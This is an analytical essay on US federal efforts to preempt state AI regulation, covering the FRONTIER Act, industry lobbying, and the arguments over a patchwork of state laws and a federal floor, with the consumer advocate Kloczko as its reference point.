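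The FTC's draft has the most ambitious legal theory. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. Under the draft's theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is forcing the developer to deceive its users, so federal law overrides the state law. The draft applies this reasoning to laws like Colorado's, which was aimed at discrimination by automated systems. EPIC told the commission in July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". No court has yet ruled on the theory.

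In California, the order caused more confusion than change. State Senator Josh Becker, who co-authored the state's companion chatbot law, wondered whether the order affected it, since only parts of the law concern children. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* noted that the order has exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Those exemptions limit what the advisers could recommend to Congress, but they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

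In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. That advice has held up well. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Colorado is a possible exception. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder law that relies mainly on notices to consumers, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the old one. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had amended the law before, so it is hard to say how much they mattered.

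KQED's report quotes the governor, the attorney general, two legislators and the head of Common Sense Media criticizing the order. It doesn't quote Kloczko, and he doesn't appear to have commented elsewhere.

### The bills of 2026

The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its March 2026 framework, which remains a recommendation. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

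Obernolte then found a Democratic partner, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange. It would have required large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers.

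In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It adds an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft.

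The preemption clause, in section 9, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI rather than build it.

The bill would make it hard for California to strengthen SB 53, which deals with developers' safety disclosures and incident reports. But the CPPA's rules apply to lenders, employers and others that use automated systems to make decisions, and a surveillance pricing law would apply to sellers. Both should survive unless courts read the word "developer" broadly, a risk Broadband Breakfast raises. The bill therefore threatens much less of Kloczko's work than the moratorium did. The bigger threat to the CPPA's rules in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, the privacy bill the agency opposed in June.

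As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act has not become law and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Its terms may change, since Trahan published a new outline on November 19 calling for "floor preemption", which Consumer Watchdog had asked for in privacy law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Trahan will have more say over the wording. Kloczko does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill in either form.

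### Who lobbied for preemption, and what they spent

Some of the largest AI companies asked for preemption openly. In March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen said that a patchwork of state rules on the most advanced models would be "really damaging", according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He also called the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable", which lends some support to Kloczko's earlier case against a federal privacy ceiling.

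In federal lobbying disclosures, companies report a total every quarter and list the bills and issues they raised, but they don't have to divide the total among them or say which side they took. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Adding these figures together as money spent on preemption would be a mistake, because Meta lobbies on many other subjects and Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

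Campaign money is easier to connect to the issue. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial commitments. (A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but can't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.) The group wants one national AI policy instead of differing state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

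Access to the White House may have mattered more than either kind of spending. KQED describes David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who became Trump's AI adviser, as a leader of the failed attempts to get a moratorium through Congress. When Trump signed the order, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised him for creating "space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job". Sacks's role is better evidence of industry influence than most of the dollar figures, though it doesn't appear in any company's lobbying total.

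Preemption also has supporters outside the industry. In January 2026 a coalition letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), requested a temporary override of certain state AI laws. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group founded by the Koch brothers, has long opposed many kinds of regulation. Opponents of preemption also lobby, sometimes with public money. Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026) reported in May that the CPPA was sending Kemp to Washington to urge lawmakers not to override state laws.

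The records support the charge that major AI companies and investors wanted preemption and spent heavily on politicians and groups that favor it. They don't show that the industry was united or that its money could get a law passed, since the moratorium lost 99 to 1 and the defense bill passed without it. The response to Obernolte and Trahan's June draft further complicates the charge. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft. If Kloczko is right, companies would welcome preemption but object to the audits and penalties that came with it. Their opposition is consistent with that, though they may also have had ordinary objections to the drafting.

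## Should states stay free to set AI safety rules?

Kloczko defends state authority by arguing that Congress rarely legislates on technology, that states can respond to new harms sooner, and that a federal law shaped by the industry would take away protections people already have. He made these arguments about privacy, and others who share his view have extended them to AI.

The claim about Congress is Kloczko's own, from his April 2024 Consumer Watchdog post on California's bills. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, makes the same point about AI in *Stop AI Preemption*.

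Kloczko made only part of the argument that states can respond quickly. In Consumer Watchdog's May 2024 letter to the House about APRA, he warned that "rogue algorithms" could do damage during the two years the FTC would be given to write its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and six state attorneys general made the fuller argument when they wrote to the Senate against the moratorium. They argued that state privacy authorities often receive the first complaints about a new practice and can act on them quickly. Colorado, for example, extended its privacy law to data about people's brain activity, and other states copied it.

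Kloczko also makes the claim about lost protections. In the letter, he wrote that the lid APRA would put on progress was "likely never to be opened again". His fear makes more sense if Congress seldom passes technology laws, as he argues, because it would then seldom repair a bad one. But this is an argument only against a weak federal ceiling, and in the same letter he asked Congress to pass a floor that states could exceed.

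Brookings, a Washington think tank, explains Congress's inaction differently. It considered the 2022 privacy bill strong and blamed Californians' pride in their own law for holding up the bill. If Brookings is right, groups like Consumer Watchdog helped cause the inaction they complain about. They could reply that they objected to the preemption clause, which the sponsors were free to change. Even so, Congress has a thin record of passing technology legislation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged a House subcommittee in September 2025 to override state AI laws, but the newest technology statute he listed as a precedent in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) dates from 1998.

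### Laws that spread

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. By 2022 every other state had a similar law, as the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general pointed out.

Other states have also followed California's 2018 privacy law with their own. Butler (2025), who directs EPIC, counted nineteen states with general privacy laws in July 2025. By April 2026 there were nearly two dozen, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). More than a dozen of these laws let people opt out of automated processing used in legally significant decisions, so they already cover some uses of AI.

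These examples show that one state can act early and others will follow, but the process can be slow. The breach laws took up to twenty years to reach every state, and more than half the states still have no general privacy law.

The strongest version did not always spread, either. While Washington State was debating its own privacy bill, GeekWire contrasted California's consumer-friendly law with the more industry-friendly one that Virginia passed in 2021. The state officials who wrote to the Senate called the various privacy laws "remarkably consistent" and credited cooperation among states. EPIC told Congress that the similarity reflects "Big Tech's influence". Both explanations may be partly right. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, which weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. But if companies shaped the common text, its spread is less of a victory for consumers.

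### What a patchwork costs

Thierer warned Congress that AI developers could face dozens of definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI. At a debate on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thought small firms would suffer most and that some services might leave the strictest states. The coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026) adds that companies pass compliance costs on to customers.

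How much different rules cost depends on how they differ. Suppose three states regulate hiring software:

- If they require 10, 20 and 30 days' notice to applicants, the vendor can give everyone 30 days and follow a single rule.
- If each state requires its own test for bias, the vendor must pay for three tests.
- If one state requires the vendor to keep an applicant's data for auditors and another requires it to delete the same data, the vendor can't obey both.

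The best-known estimate of preemption's value doesn't separate these cases. CCIA's chief economist calculated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, so the figure is weak evidence about compliance costs. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Thierer cited more than 1,000 pending bills as proof of the danger, but companies have to obey only the ones that pass.

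A more useful estimate comes from the California privacy agency, which put the first-year cost of its original rules on automated decisions at $834 million. But that is the cost of one state's rules, and an equally strict national law would impose it too. The cost of a patchwork is the extra amount companies pay because state laws differ, which neither estimate measures.

Sanders and Schneier (2025) reply in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. This is a good answer for Google or Meta, but not for a start-up with no legal department. But laws on the most advanced models largely spare small firms. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The worry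 about small firms is a stronger objection to rules on automated decisions, which can apply to ordinary employers and lenders.

Some Democratic governors share the concern. Thierer quoted Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who said in May 2025 that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". A year later CCIA asked Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, because it might fragment regulation, but he signed it. He evidently didn't think the patchwork was bad enough to leave Connecticut without a law.

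### When one state sets the rules for everyone

States are supposed to work as laboratories, each trying its own approach. Thierer argues that this fails when one or two large states regulate heavily, because companies will follow the strictest rules everywhere and no other state can test a lighter approach. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told the subcommittee. People in other states would also be affected by rules written by legislators they can't vote out.

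People on Kloczko's side largely agree that one state's rules can become standards for the whole country. EPIC wrote that California has "effectively set privacy standards for users across the country". Microsoft promised in 2019 to extend the core protections of strong state privacy laws to its customers everywhere, Fortune reported that year. California has passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state, according to KQED.

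This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about a patchwork of state laws. If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they have only one rule to obey, so both objections can be true only of different laws.

Microsoft chose to extend those privacy rights beyond California, but another company could have limited them to Californians. The developer of an advanced AI model can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so a law such as SB 53 affects Ohioans whether or not they want it. Kloczko stressed in his letter that nearly 10 million Californians had voted for their privacy rights, but those votes can justify only rules for California. A better reply is that Ohioans currently have no federal rule on AI safety that their own representatives helped write. Thierer's objection is a good reason for Congress to write one, but it hardly justifies stopping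 California without putting a federal rule in place, as the moratorium would have done.

### Interstate commerce and China

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on that commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. Thierer wants Congress to act before the courts decide which AI laws go too far. He argues that AI products improve as more people use them, and that state barriers would slow that improvement.

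Congress clearly has broad power to override state laws, although Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium strained the limits of that power by barring state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal one. But Congress still has to decide when to use that power, so this part of Thierer's case depends on how much harm the state laws do.

He also argues that a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" in the competition with China. He doesn't estimate how much these laws would slow American companies, and many of them have little to do with that competition. For instance, a rule about which customers get their groceries first is unlikely to affect it.

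Thierer is more persuasive when he says that state officials lack the classified intelligence and technical expertise to judge the security risks of the most advanced models. Some defenders of the states would also give the federal government the main role in handling those risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. David Beier, once Vice President Al Gore's domestic policy adviser, writes in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that SB 53 is a good start. He regards such laws as temporary and accepts that a similar federal law could replace them.

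Thierer would go further and stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination by AI, which would rule out much of what Kloczko supports. States could still punish harm afterwards under their general laws, but that works badly when people can't see the harm. The restaurant worker in Kloczko's CalMatters commentary might never learn that scheduling software was penalizing her, so she wouldn't know to complain.

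### A federal floor

Like Kloczko, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) has asked for a federal floor in privacy law. Trahan's November outline would apply the idea to AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, points to the Clean Air Act as a model. At the December debate, Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections.

One objection to a federal floor is that state laws could still differ above it. How much of a problem that is depends on how high Congress sets the floor. If it matches the strongest state law, other states will have little reason to go further, and companies will face nearly the same rules everywhere. If it is low, states will keep adding their own requirements. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake" wasn't the objective and that companies wanted a harmonized national approach. A high floor would give them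 much of that but wouldn't guarantee it, since California could always go further.

Butler would leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to the ordinary rule that federal law prevails. That rule wouldn't help a company facing contradictory requirements from two states unless Congress legislated on the disputed point.

Other compromises give states less freedom:

- TechFreedom, a technology policy group, would have Congress stop states from applying their own laws to AI but let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer protection law. That would add enforcers, but states couldn't write a rule for a new harm.
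- Congress could limit preemption to a few years, as Obernolte and Trahan's June draft did. Fiefia objected that even "three years is a lifetime in AI".
- Hung favors federal baselines combined with waivers, which would let some states depart from the federal rules. States that needed a waiver would still depend on Washington's permission.

A federal minimum standard suits Kloczko's concerns best because states could still set stricter rules if he is right about Congress and lobbyists weaken the federal one.

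### Why trust states if companies win in Sacramento?

Kloczko's criticisms of industry lobbying and federal preemption seem to undermine each other. In July 2025 he wrote for Consumer Watchdog that California's privacy agency had drifted from its origins "to cave to the demands of large companies". If companies can get their way in Sacramento, leaving AI rules to the states may just give them more places to do so. He doesn't appear to have addressed this problem directly, but supporters of state AI laws could answer it in several ways.

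One argument for leaving states free to set AI safety rules is that fifty legislatures are harder for industry to win over than one Congress. CCIA's defeat in Connecticut is a small example. But companies can reuse the same bill language from state to state. Kloczko reported that wording similar to Workday's model bill had appeared in six states, and EPIC sees industry influence behind the similarities among state privacy laws. Advocates can lose in most states and still succeed if companies follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, but that state is usually California, where Kloczko says companies often get their way.

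Another answer is that a defeat in one state isn't final. Newsom vetoed the browser opt-out bill in 2024 and signed a narrower version a year later, though the surveillance pricing bill failed in both 2025 and 2026. Companies can try again too, as supporters of preemption did within months of losing the Senate vote. But supporters of a defeated state bill can bring it back or try another state, while a federal ceiling would stop those attempts everywhere until Congress changed the law. This is the best reason for people who distrust Sacramento to oppose preemption anyway.

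Kloczko might also say he trusts voters more than legislators. California's privacy law followed a citizens' ballot initiative, and the 2020 measure protects it from legislators. But the privacy agency still narrowed its rules, so a ballot measure doesn't prevent regulators from weakening a law as they implement it. Many states also don't let citizens propose laws.

Kloczko makes a more helpful point when he concedes that, even after the cuts, Californians would be better protected than people in most states. Companies had weakened the rules but not eliminated them, whereas the moratorium would have made them unenforceable for ten years.

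Together these answers make his position consistent, since he only has to show that state regulation is likely to work better than a federal ceiling, not that states regulate well. But his complaints about Sacramento also strengthen the case for a federal floor. If California's legislators and regulators give in to companies as readily as he says, Californians need minimum rules that the state can't weaken.
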